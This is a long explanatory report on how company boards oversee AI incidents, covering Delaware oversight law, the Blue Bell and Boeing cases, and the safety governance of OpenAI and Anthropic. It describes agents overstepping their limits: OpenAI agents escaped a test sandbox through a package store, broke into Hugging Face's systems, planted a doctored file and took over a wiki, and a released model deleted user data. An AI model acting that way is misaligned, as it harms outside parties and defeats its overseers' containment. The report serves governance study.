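# Board oversight of AI incidents: how companies report, assess and respond to unexpected behaviour by their systems

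## What an AI incident is and who answers for it inside a company

Board oversight of AI incidents is the work that a company's board of directors does when an AI system behaves in a way its developer did not intend. Directors oversee the managers who run the company, and they can replace the chief executive. They do not operate the AI systems themselves, and they usually learn of trouble from the same managers they oversee. The subject became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a series of such incidents and Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI reported similar ones, in several cases months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

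### Agents, sandboxes and the stages of a model's life

Most of the 2026 cases involve agents, which are AI models that a developer has set up to take actions with software tools over many steps, such as browsing the web, writing and running code, or using an email account. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a European Union definition under which agents pursue goals with little step-by-step instruction, while older systems carry out single tasks. When an agent fails, investigators have to examine a long trail of commands, stored notes and messages to other agents, whereas the evidence of a chatbot's failure may be one question and one answer. Every step in an agent's trail may look harmless when read alone.

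Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from other systems and the internet. Sandboxes are seldom sealed completely. Agents need ordinary software packages to do their tasks. According to OpenAI's 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company supplied these packages through an internal store connected to the outside world. The agents got out of the sandbox mainly through this store.

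What an event means depends partly on what the company was doing with the model at the time. In training, the developer is still adjusting the model, often by setting it tasks and rewarding success. In May 2026, according to OpenAI's report, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it relied on online files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to force a route to the internet through the package store, but failed.

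Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it behaves. When developers test a dangerous skill, such as hacking, they switch off some safeguards so that the score reflects the model's full ability. Containment then depends more on the sandbox. Outside bodies also run evaluations, in which case the developer may be the last to learn of an incident. On August 3, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of a test begun on July 25. The institute had found 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving another laboratory's.

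A company may also have its own staff use a model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Incidents happen during this internal use too, and OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that they had led it to pause internal deployment of a new long-running model. Public release is the last stage, when the people at risk are customers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, monitors press reports about AI. One entry in its monitor, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), records complaints from several developers that the model had erased their data without permission. A machine wrote the summary from news coverage, so it is better evidence of the complaints than of their cause.

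OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out a different main safeguard for each stage of a system's use. During research, the company contains systems in sandboxes. For internal use, it adds close monitoring and tests for misalignment, which is when a system pursues aims or uses methods that its developer did not intend. After release, it also has to guard against misuse by the public.

### Anomalies, near misses and incidents

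An anomaly is behaviour that engineers did not expect and that nobody has yet explained or classed as an incident. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged a port sweep, a systematic check for open network connections, inside the research environment. A faulty script, a human intruder or a model under test could trigger such an alert. Responders traced this one to an evaluation.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In July an OpenAI agent replaced a trusted file in the package store with a doctored one. Any machine that fetched the file could have run the agent's code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

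An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes harm, crosses a set boundary or shows that a safeguard has failed. The main example below is the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI agents being tested reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

An event can fit more than one of these labels. The doctored file harmed nobody, but the agent had to cross a boundary to plant it, so the event was both a near miss and an incident. "Anomaly" differs from the other labels because it describes how much people know at the time. The port sweep stopped being an anomaly when someone worked out where it came from, although the agents' conduct had not changed.

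Other bodies define incidents differently. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls a potential danger a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and finds that most policy definitions depend on whether harm has occurred, and that statutory definitions are narrower still.

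One argument for the narrow definition is that a legal definition fixes who must report what, and harm is easier to establish than the possibility of harm. A broad definition also means more alerts for people to sort, and Sidhu and colleagues already count alert volume as a growing burden. The practice of older industries supports the broad definition. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites international aviation rules that require investigation of near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking framework, which uses near-miss data as an input to risk management. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

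The broad definition, which includes events that caused no harm, is better for a board. Directors are supposed to find out whether the company's controls work, and if only harmful events count as incidents, they learn that a control has failed only after someone has been harmed. OpenAI has taken a similar approach to disclosure. Under a framework it published in September 2026, an event can qualify for a public report even if it caused no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

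### Events that fit no existing category

Companies already have procedures for security incidents and for unsafe products, but often neither covers AI.

In the standard picture of a security incident, as Pustozerova and colleagues describe it, a malicious actor exploits a weakness in a system, the system's operator is the victim, and a repair makes the next attack harder. Security in this sense means protecting the AI system from outsiders, whereas safety means preventing the system from harming them. Their proposal, which draws on 23 experts, focuses on attacks against agents. They mention that their method might extend to the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, in which the agents themselves broke in.

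A product-safety incident involves something a company has already released. Much of the writing on AI incidents also assumes a release. Sidhu and colleagues discuss monitoring only for systems the public already uses, and Neilon (2024), in *From Crisis to Control*, describes a four-stage response plan (prepare, monitor, execute, recover) that begins at deployment.

A misaligned agent under test can fall outside both. Hugging Face suffered what looked like an ordinary break-in, but OpenAI had no outside attacker and no affected customer, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype OpenAI never planned to sell.

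How a company categorises an incident determines which procedure applies and therefore who is notified. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets frontier AI laws, describes separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. After July, OpenAI conceded in its technical report that agent behaviour does not always fit neatly into either category, and said it would add a protocol for misalignment to the safety plan.

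A smaller case shows that an event may not fit existing reporting categories. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site. OpenAI officials knew but did not disclose it. The company later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the takeover does not fit neatly into either category.

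Missing vocabulary explains at most part of this. The *Frontier Governance Framework* itself describes OpenAI's safety plan as already broad in scope and covering many types of event. The lack of a category may explain confusion over which team should respond, but it explains a decision to stay silent less well.

### From the on-call engineer to the board

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor, who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, argue that companies should answer for harm their agents do, even when nobody intended it, during development and evaluation as well as after release. In their essay, which The Indian Express summarised, they reject the impression that nobody at the company is answerable, which press accounts can give when they call such agents "rogue", as they often do. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, told the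 newspaper that companies describe a system as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, but as a mere tool that some user misapplied when the harm is mundane, and both descriptions shift responsibility away from the company.

Within the company, the first person to respond to an incident is usually an on-call engineer, whose turn it is to handle alerts at any hour. Alerts come from automated monitors, but also from colleagues, users, regulators and journalists, all of which the *Frontier Governance Framework* lists as channels. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The engineer is the first to judge whether an alert signals a real problem, and sometimes has to make a much more serious judgement. After the port sweep of June 27, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there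 was no need to stop the evaluation.

If the matter looks serious, an incident commander takes over. Software companies borrowed the title from the emergency services. The commander runs the operational response during the incident, deciding who works on what, which systems to isolate and when to call in more people. The role is not assigned by seniority, so a commander may direct people who normally outrank them. Not every company describes such a role publicly. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, mentions response teams but no commander.

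The executives accountable for the risk sit above the commander. The chief information security officer protects the company's networks, data and model files. The head of safety, whose exact title varies, answers for how models behave and whether their safeguards are adequate. Both are responsible when an agent breaks out of a sandbox. Lawyers join early, because an incident may create duties to tell outsiders. The chief executive settles disputes between these officers, commits money and staff, and decides what to take to the directors, unless that is already set by a rule.

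The safety committee is a small group of directors who oversee the safety and security of the company's AI systems. It reports to the full board and can question the security and safety chiefs for longer than the full board has time to. The full board deals with matters that affect the whole company, such as strategy, legal exposure and the position of the chief executive.

Directors work on a much slower schedule than everyone below them. Boards of large companies commonly hold four to eight scheduled meetings a year, and committees meet about as often, although a chair can call a special meeting at short notice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no timetable for directors' meetings. Its passage on incidents provides for notice to "appropriate internal teams" but does not specify when directors must be told.

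### Oversight and management

That difference in pace is one reason companies separate management from oversight. Management means controlling a risk by designing the sandbox, watching the alerts and shutting down the test, while oversight means checking that managers do so. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code on a single machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A committee of part-time directors could not have managed that response, but months earlier it could have asked who had the authority to halt a test and whether anyone had tried doing so.

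OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out this division. An internal group of safety leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The details may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The company followed the same division after the July intrusion. It ran the review itself, with outside advisers, and told Fortune that the committee was overseeing the work (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026).

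A committee or full board that governs incidents receives reports, assesses them, and recommends or orders a response. Receiving reports depends on somebody having decided beforehand which events must be reported and how fast. Assessment is harder for directors than for anyone else in the chain, because they rely on evidence gathered by people who may be judging their own work. A chief executive can turn down a recommendation from an advisory group, but ignoring an order from the board is riskier because the board can replace the chief executive.

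## The legal duty of directors to watch for warning signs

Company law gives directors a reason to make sure that incident reports reach the board. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, as are many large US companies. Directors of Delaware corporations have a duty of oversight, which requires them to try in good faith to learn of serious problems inside the company and not to knowingly ignore the problems they hear about.

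### From Graham to Caremark

Directors once had no duty to look for wrongdoing until something made them suspicious. Employees of Allis-Chalmers, a manufacturer, broke antitrust law without the directors' knowledge, and stockholders argued that the directors should have known. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1963). It held that directors could trust their employees unless they had cause for suspicion, and did not have to run a "corporate system of espionage".

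The Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) changed this. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid more than $250 million in fines and civil penalties after its employees committed crimes, and stockholders blamed the directors for weak internal controls. Chancellor William Allen was approving a settlement, so he did not have to decide whether the directors were liable. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that gives them timely and accurate information, including on whether the company is obeying the law. He left the system's level of detail to their judgment.

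In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard and said that directors breach the duty if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, ignoring its warnings. The case involved a bank that had paid $50 million in fines because its employees did not comply with a law against money laundering. The suit failed because the board had put real resources into compliance, even though that effort had not prevented the violations.

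Both kinds of breach require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. A Delaware company's charter may protect directors from having to pay damages for careless decisions, but Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026) explains that no charter can excuse disloyalty or bad faith.

The claim belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss, and the board normally decides whether the company should sue. Since directors are unlikely to sue themselves, a stockholder can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. To do so without first asking the board, the stockholder has to show, with specific facts, that at least half of the directors could not impartially consider a request to sue, often because they face a substantial likelihood of liability. Most of the rulings below concern this early stage.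 A judge who lets a claim go forward has decided only that the stockholders' allegations are sufficient, not that anyone broke the law.

### What Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors never heard

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Strine let an oversight claim go forward against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. In 2015 listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread through the company's plants and into its products, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

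According to the complaint, managers had years of warning. Inspectors had reported problems since 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons waiting to be filled. The company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but none of them appears in the board's minutes. The directors heard only good news about sanitation, such as an executive's remark in September 2014 that an outside audit had gone well. They first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after a limited recall, and then left the response to management.

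Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular time for the subject at board meetings, and no rule that managers must pass safety reports to the directors. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Strine found this inadequate because managers at any company will mention operations to the board, and complying with routine regulations shows only what managers were doing. He called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold almost nothing but ice cream, and the board had made no effort to ensure that directors would hear about it.

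Boeing was a far larger company, but its board had a similar gap. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight software that depended on a single sensor pushed the planes down. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) accepted in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that the stockholders had pleaded both kinds of breach. None of the board's five standing committees was assigned to oversee aircraft safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on financial risk, and it never discussed the 737 MAX's safety from the plane's development until regulators grounded it.

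The two kinds of breach applied to different periods. As The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) describes the ruling, the directors had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash, and between the two crashes they ignored warning signs from the first. Even a board with no reporting channel learns of a disaster from the news, and after that it can't claim it didn't know.

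The Boeing lawsuit settled for $237.5 million, paid to the company itself, and Boeing agreed to reform its board. It created an Aerospace Safety Committee and agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and stockholders sued again. The reforms mattered in that case, which Zurn (2026) dismissed in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

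By then the full board was discussing safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. One type of report was meant to reach the board or the committee within 24 hours of a significant safety incident, or as soon as was practicable. The stockholders searched the board's papers and devoted 95 pages of their complaint to what they called red flags. Zurn held that a red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, and that it must point to something similar to the harm that followed. Many of the stockholders' examples were ordinary manufacturing risks. Others were unrelated to the door plug, or were so vague that directors could not have known what the underlying problem was.

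The Delaware court gave Boeing's directors considerable leeway on one problem. Workers were certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly, and according to a 2023 report, efforts to fix this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". The court did not consider this a red flag, because managers were still working on the problem and had not told the board that it needed to act. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recommends that boards assign responsibility for critical risks, maintain a route for escalating them, and record how directors responded. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* interprets the ruling as reducing directors' exposure to liability.

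Under this duty, a board that receives many mildly worrying reports is better protected in court than one that receives none, whether or not the reports improve safety. Still, the duty did change Boeing. Because stockholders sued, its directors got a channel for safety information, which they had previously lacked.

### Business risk and legal risk

Courts are much less willing to hold directors liable for failing to watch business risk, meaning the chance that a lawful decision turns out badly. Deciding how much risk to take is central to a director's job, and a judge who already knows the outcome is badly placed to say what the right decision was. After Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, its stockholders argued that the directors had ignored signs of trouble in the market. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim in 2009.

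The court extended this reasoning to cybersecurity in 2022, in a case about hackers who had planted malicious code in software that SolarWinds then distributed to its customers. The judge wrote, in a passage Zurn later quoted, that how much to spend on preventing crimes by outsiders is a business question unless a statute or regulation says otherwise. He accepted that directors might be liable for ignoring a business risk in an extreme case, but said that no Delaware court had held them liable on that basis alone. He dismissed the case, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision.

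Directors may accept the risk that a lawful product will lose money, but they have no discretion to break the law, even when a safety regulation is expensive to follow. Blue Bell was subject to federal food rules and Boeing to federal aviation rules, so both boards had to monitor legal compliance as well as commercial risk.

Business risk and legal risk are hard to separate in practice, because a problem such as an inexperienced workforce makes both defective and illegal products more likely. The door plug came off because of poor manufacturing, and regulators later alleged 97 instances of noncompliance, but Zurn still classed many of the earlier warnings as business risk. Judges seem to require a warning about the violation itself before they treat the matter as legal.

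### Whether officers owe the same duty

The Court of Chancery held in January 2023 that officers, the executives who run the company, also owe a duty of oversight. The case concerned sexual harassment at McDonald's, and the court allowed a claim against the company's former head of human resources. About five weeks later, it dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes another case, in which the court held that both senior officers and directors can face claims for failing to respond in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct.

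An officer's duty generally covers only the area he or she runs, although the McDonald's ruling allowed that some warnings might be so serious that any officer should report them. At an AI developer, the head of safety and the chief information security officer would face the most legal risk, because they hear of incidents first. If one of them deliberately hid from the board that agents had broken out of a sandbox, the claim against that officer would be stronger than any claim against directors who had heard nothing.

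The board controls the company's claims against its officers, so a stockholder can pursue one only if the directors cannot judge the matter impartially. In both Boeing cases, the claims against officers failed because this condition was not met. At Blue Bell they survived, partly because one director owed his whole career to the chief executive's family.

### The argument for applying the duty to AI incidents

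Directors of any company must make a good-faith effort to monitor its main legal risks, and no rule exempts AI from this duty of oversight. It is harder to show that directors of a frontier AI developer, a company building the most capable models, need a reporting channel specifically for AI incidents and risk liability without one. That claim depends on three premises.

**Some risks are so important to a company that its board must have its own way of hearing about them.** *Marchand* is good authority for this. The law professor Pierluigi Matera, in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), also reads the case as making the court's inquiry more searching. The objection is that when a risk is critical, stockholders get closer court scrutiny of the board's oversight and little more. Even for critical operations, courts do not expect directors to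 know everything. Software security was plainly central to SolarWinds, and its directors still won. The premise therefore supports a duty to build a channel, but does little to establish how good the channel has to be.

**Loss of control over models is such a risk at a frontier developer.** OpenAI's agents broke into another company's production systems, and OpenAI paused internal use of a model because of other incidents. A developer that cannot contain its systems may have to stop training or selling them, as Blue Bell had to stop making ice cream. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* argues that oversight scattered across a company's operations does not satisfy the duty, and that directors need to see AI risk across the whole company.

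The comparison is weaker for two reasons. A derivative suit recovers the company's losses, and so far outsiders have borne much of the harm from escaped agents. If an incident costs the developer little, the suit can recover little, however badly the board behaved. The comparison also fits some developers better than others. Anthropic sells little besides AI, whereas Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and could survive a long pause in model development.

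Directors might also argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) points out that AI systems are often black boxes whose behaviour even the people monitoring them struggle to explain. This helps a board that set up a reporting system and missed something, but not a board that set up none, because the legal test is whether directors tried to watch for problems.

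**New statutes make handling AI incidents a matter of legal compliance.** California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some developers to report serious incidents. If a board knows that its company is missing a statutory deadline and does nothing, the business-risk defence no longer covers that decision. The argument depends most on this premise, because without a legal obligation an AI incident looks much like the losses at Citigroup and SolarWinds.

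The reporting duty is also narrow, because it does not require a company to prevent an escape. Stockholders could therefore more easily challenge a board that ignored late reports than one that approved a weak sandbox, even though the weak sandbox probably did more damage. Akin contrasts AI with financial reporting, where securities rules govern who sits on an audit committee and require it to have a written charter, so directors know the minimum. AI regulation gives them no comparable baseline.

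SolarWinds may be a less favourable precedent for developers than it looks, because the judge was discussing crimes that outsiders commit against a company. When a developer's own agents break into someone else's computers, the company is the source of the intrusion, and laws against hacking may apply to it. But those laws usually depend on what a person intended, and courts have not settled whose intent counts when an agent acts without instructions.

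The incidents of 2026 show what a red-flag claim would involve. In May, an OpenAI agent tried to reach the internet through the package store, and in July other agents got out mainly through the same store. The warning matched the harm much more closely than anything the stockholders found at Boeing. But the May attempt failed, and engineers could reasonably have seen it as a problem to fix. A stockholder would have to show that directors knew of the attempt, understood at the time how serious it was, and consciously did nothing.

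Few oversight claims get that far. Judges have repeatedly called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. In *Marchand*, Strine cited a case in which the court dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors even though customers had died. In September 2026, Yehonatan Shiman noted on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to do so. The parties settled on the second day.

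The argument is convincing against a frontier developer whose board has no regular way of hearing about AI incidents, but weak against one with a safety committee that meets, receives reports and asks questions. OpenAI has such a committee, so a suit against its directors would probably have to rest on specific warnings that they saw and ignored.

### How public-benefit status changes the duty

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that state a public purpose in their charters. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose. OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule for safety decisions and must consider only the mission when making them.

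The balancing requirement adds to the duty of oversight, so directors of a public benefit corporation must still set up a reporting system and heed its warnings. They must also consider a wider range of harm. A break-in at another company may cost the developer nothing, but the directors must weigh the interests of the people affected by it. Public benefit status also makes it easier to justify an expensive pause. Directors of an ordinary company could defend a pause too, but they would have to explain how it served the stockholders in the long run.

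The law gives these directors generous protection in return. A court will accept their balancing decision if they were informed and had no personal stake in it, and if a person of sound judgment could have approved it. For incidents, being informed matters most. A board that approves a release without knowing that the model escaped a sandbox the month before may lose the protection, at least if it made no attempt to find out. Even then, directors would seldom owe damages, because failing to strike the right balance does not count as bad faith unless they had a conflict of interest or the charter says it does.

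### Who can sue

The people a public benefit corporation is supposed to consider cannot enforce the balancing requirement. Under Section 365, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the company's public purpose. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for its losses from the break-in, but not for neglecting the public benefit.

Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the company's shares can bring a suit over balancing. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. In a private developer worth $100 billion, 2% is $2 billion of stock, which only founders and very large investors are likely to hold. An ordinary oversight claim has no minimum holding, so an employee with a few shares could bring one. The employee would need evidence, which the stockholders in both *Marchand* and the 2026 Boeing case sought by using their right to inspect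 company records, including board minutes.

Stockholders can also sue under federal securities law if a company misleads them about safety. After the door plug came off, a federal court in Virginia let such claims against Boeing's directors proceed while the oversight claims failed. Zurn explained that the securities claims concern what the company said about its oversight, not the oversight itself. Securities claims may be more practical against AI developers, which publish a great deal about their safeguards.

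The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI's operating company, is a nonprofit and so has no stockholders. It answers mainly to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can go to court if its directors neglect its charitable purpose. Members of the public generally cannot bring such a case. The foundation owns stock in the operating company, so it could sue that company's directors, although replacing them would be much quicker.

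The state of incorporation also matters. Microsoft, which develops its own AI models, is incorporated in Washington state, where Beresford Booth reports that the courts have not decided whether state law recognises oversight claims. In December 2025 a state appeals court declined to decide the question and dismissed a suit against Starbucks' directors on other grounds.

### Suits filed so far

In May 2026, Bongiorno and colleagues wrote that no Delaware court had yet ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk. Stockholders have since sued Alphabet's board in a federal court in California. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* that the stockholders allege the directors ignored signs that Google was unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The case concerns copyright and biometric data, and the legal obligations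 in those areas are older and clearer than any that govern the behaviour of agents.

No stockholder appears to have filed an oversight claim over an AI agent's conduct, although a private demand to a board would not be publicly visible. It is too early to conclude much from this, because such suits can take years. Blue Bell recalled all its products in April 2015, a stockholder sued in August 2017, and the decisive ruling came in June 2019. The door plug case was dismissed 31 months after the accident. At that pace, a suit over the July 2026 intrusion would reach the same stage in early 2029.

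## The bodies that oversee AI incidents and the powers they hold

A stockholder's suit may take years to reach a ruling, too late to affect how the company handled the incident. During an incident, the outcome depends on which bodies at the company can act and what powers they have. OpenAI and Anthropic have unusually elaborate arrangements. Each has a safety committee made up of directors, and a separate body that chooses most or all of the company's directors and has no duty to make money for investors.

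### Four powers

Companies describe many different arrangements as "oversight", and the word can cover four separate powers.

The power to be informed entitles a body to reports, notices and answers to its questions. An observer who attends board meetings without a vote has only this power. The power to advise lets a body recommend a course of action, which managers can reject. Advice still has some influence, because a manager who rejects a written warning may have to justify the decision later.

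A body with the power to approve or veto a decision can stop managers from going ahead, but the two powers have different effects when the body does not act. A company that needs its committee's approval to release a model has to wait until the committee votes. If the committee has only a veto, the release goes ahead unless the directors notice a problem in time, which they may not do if they meet only every two or three months.

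The power to replace managers is the power to dismiss the chief executive, or to elect the directors who can. It is the strongest of the four powers, but using it is a poor way to settle a disagreement about one model, because the company has to keep running afterwards.

A body can have one of these powers and lack the others. For example, a committee that can halt any release may first learn from news reports that an agent has escaped, when blocking a release would do little to help.

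### OpenAI's advisory group and safety committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the internal group that recommends safeguards is called the Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

California can penalise OpenAI for breaking a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the newer document leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. If that is right, OpenAI could bypass its advisers without breaking the framework that California can enforce.

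The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, has more power. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its operating company into a public benefit corporation, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the two officials obtained, several of which affect the oversight of incidents.

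OpenAI's operating company must base its safety decisions only on its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. The committee can require changes, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The Foundation also appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them.

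The extent of the committee's power is unclear. OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" matter, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to publish the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. This matters for incidents like the one in July 2026, which mainly involved a research prototype and not a product. A power to halt releases would not have stopped that test, but the broader right that Not For Private Gain describes, to approve the company's actions on safety and security, might have.

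There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

The testimony shows that the committee does more than receive presentations. But Kolter said the committee "requested" the delays, and managers agreed each time, so nobody has seen what happens when they refuse. OpenAI has not disclosed when the delays took place or why. A week's delay to a minor model would be much weaker evidence of the committee's influence than a month's delay to a flagship.

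### Staff and independence at OpenAI

Not For Private Gain published its criticism of the committee in September 2026, before the Foundation announced a new member. Among other complaints, the coalition said that all the committee's members were part-time directors and that it had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The operating company must supply the resources and personnel that the nonprofit reasonably needs under the restructuring terms.

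Because the committee lacks staff, it depends even more on managers for evidence. The coalition could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier sandbox failures before agents broke into Hugging Face. A few full-time investigators with access to the company's records could have asked about them without waiting for a meeting.

The coalition also objected that the two boards were nearly identical. Every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the operating company's board, so as Foundation directors they were supposed to check decisions they had overseen at the company. Two directors who joined both boards after the restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

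Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also has a financial interest. It holds 26% of the operating company, a stake that Not For Private Gain puts at close to $200 billion, so an expensive pause could reduce the money it has for charity.

An advantage of overlapping boards is that directors who attend the operating company's meetings hear about its problems directly, whereas a wholly separate board might depend on summaries. The rule that directors may consider only the mission also applies to the operating company's board, so in principle their duties on safety do not conflict. But nobody outside the boardroom can check what a director considered, and a director who approved a risky test has a personal reason to defend it.

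The restructuring terms required that, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter sit only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who had previously worked on preventing misalignment at OpenAI, as a director. He is also a member of the safety committee and attends the operating company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to satisfy the requirement.

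Christiano is openly worried about the risks he is responsible for overseeing. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these figures were only rough beliefs. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also said that the committee's other members took the issue seriously, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

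His arrival makes the committee more expert and more independent, but it does less to relieve the shortage of staff, since even a very capable director cannot read the logs of a thousand agents.

A stock market listing could bring further changes. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a listing. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

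### Anthropic's board, Trust and founders

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, divides control between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company's seven founders.

The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders' own company holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A majority of the founders decides how to vote that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot use it alone.

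Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. A Reuters report carried by KSL named its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, which helps their independence. But there are only two of them, and at least one runs a large company, so they are probably as short of time as OpenAI's committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the full board.

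Anthropic's managers normally decide whether a model is safe to train or release. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company writes a Risk Report assessing the dangers of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).

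The one exception is when Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway, so that its own would add relatively little. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. A company under competitive pressure would find that argument tempting. But the exception depends on the company's reason for going ahead, so an agent's escape from a sandbox would not by itself require anyone's approval.

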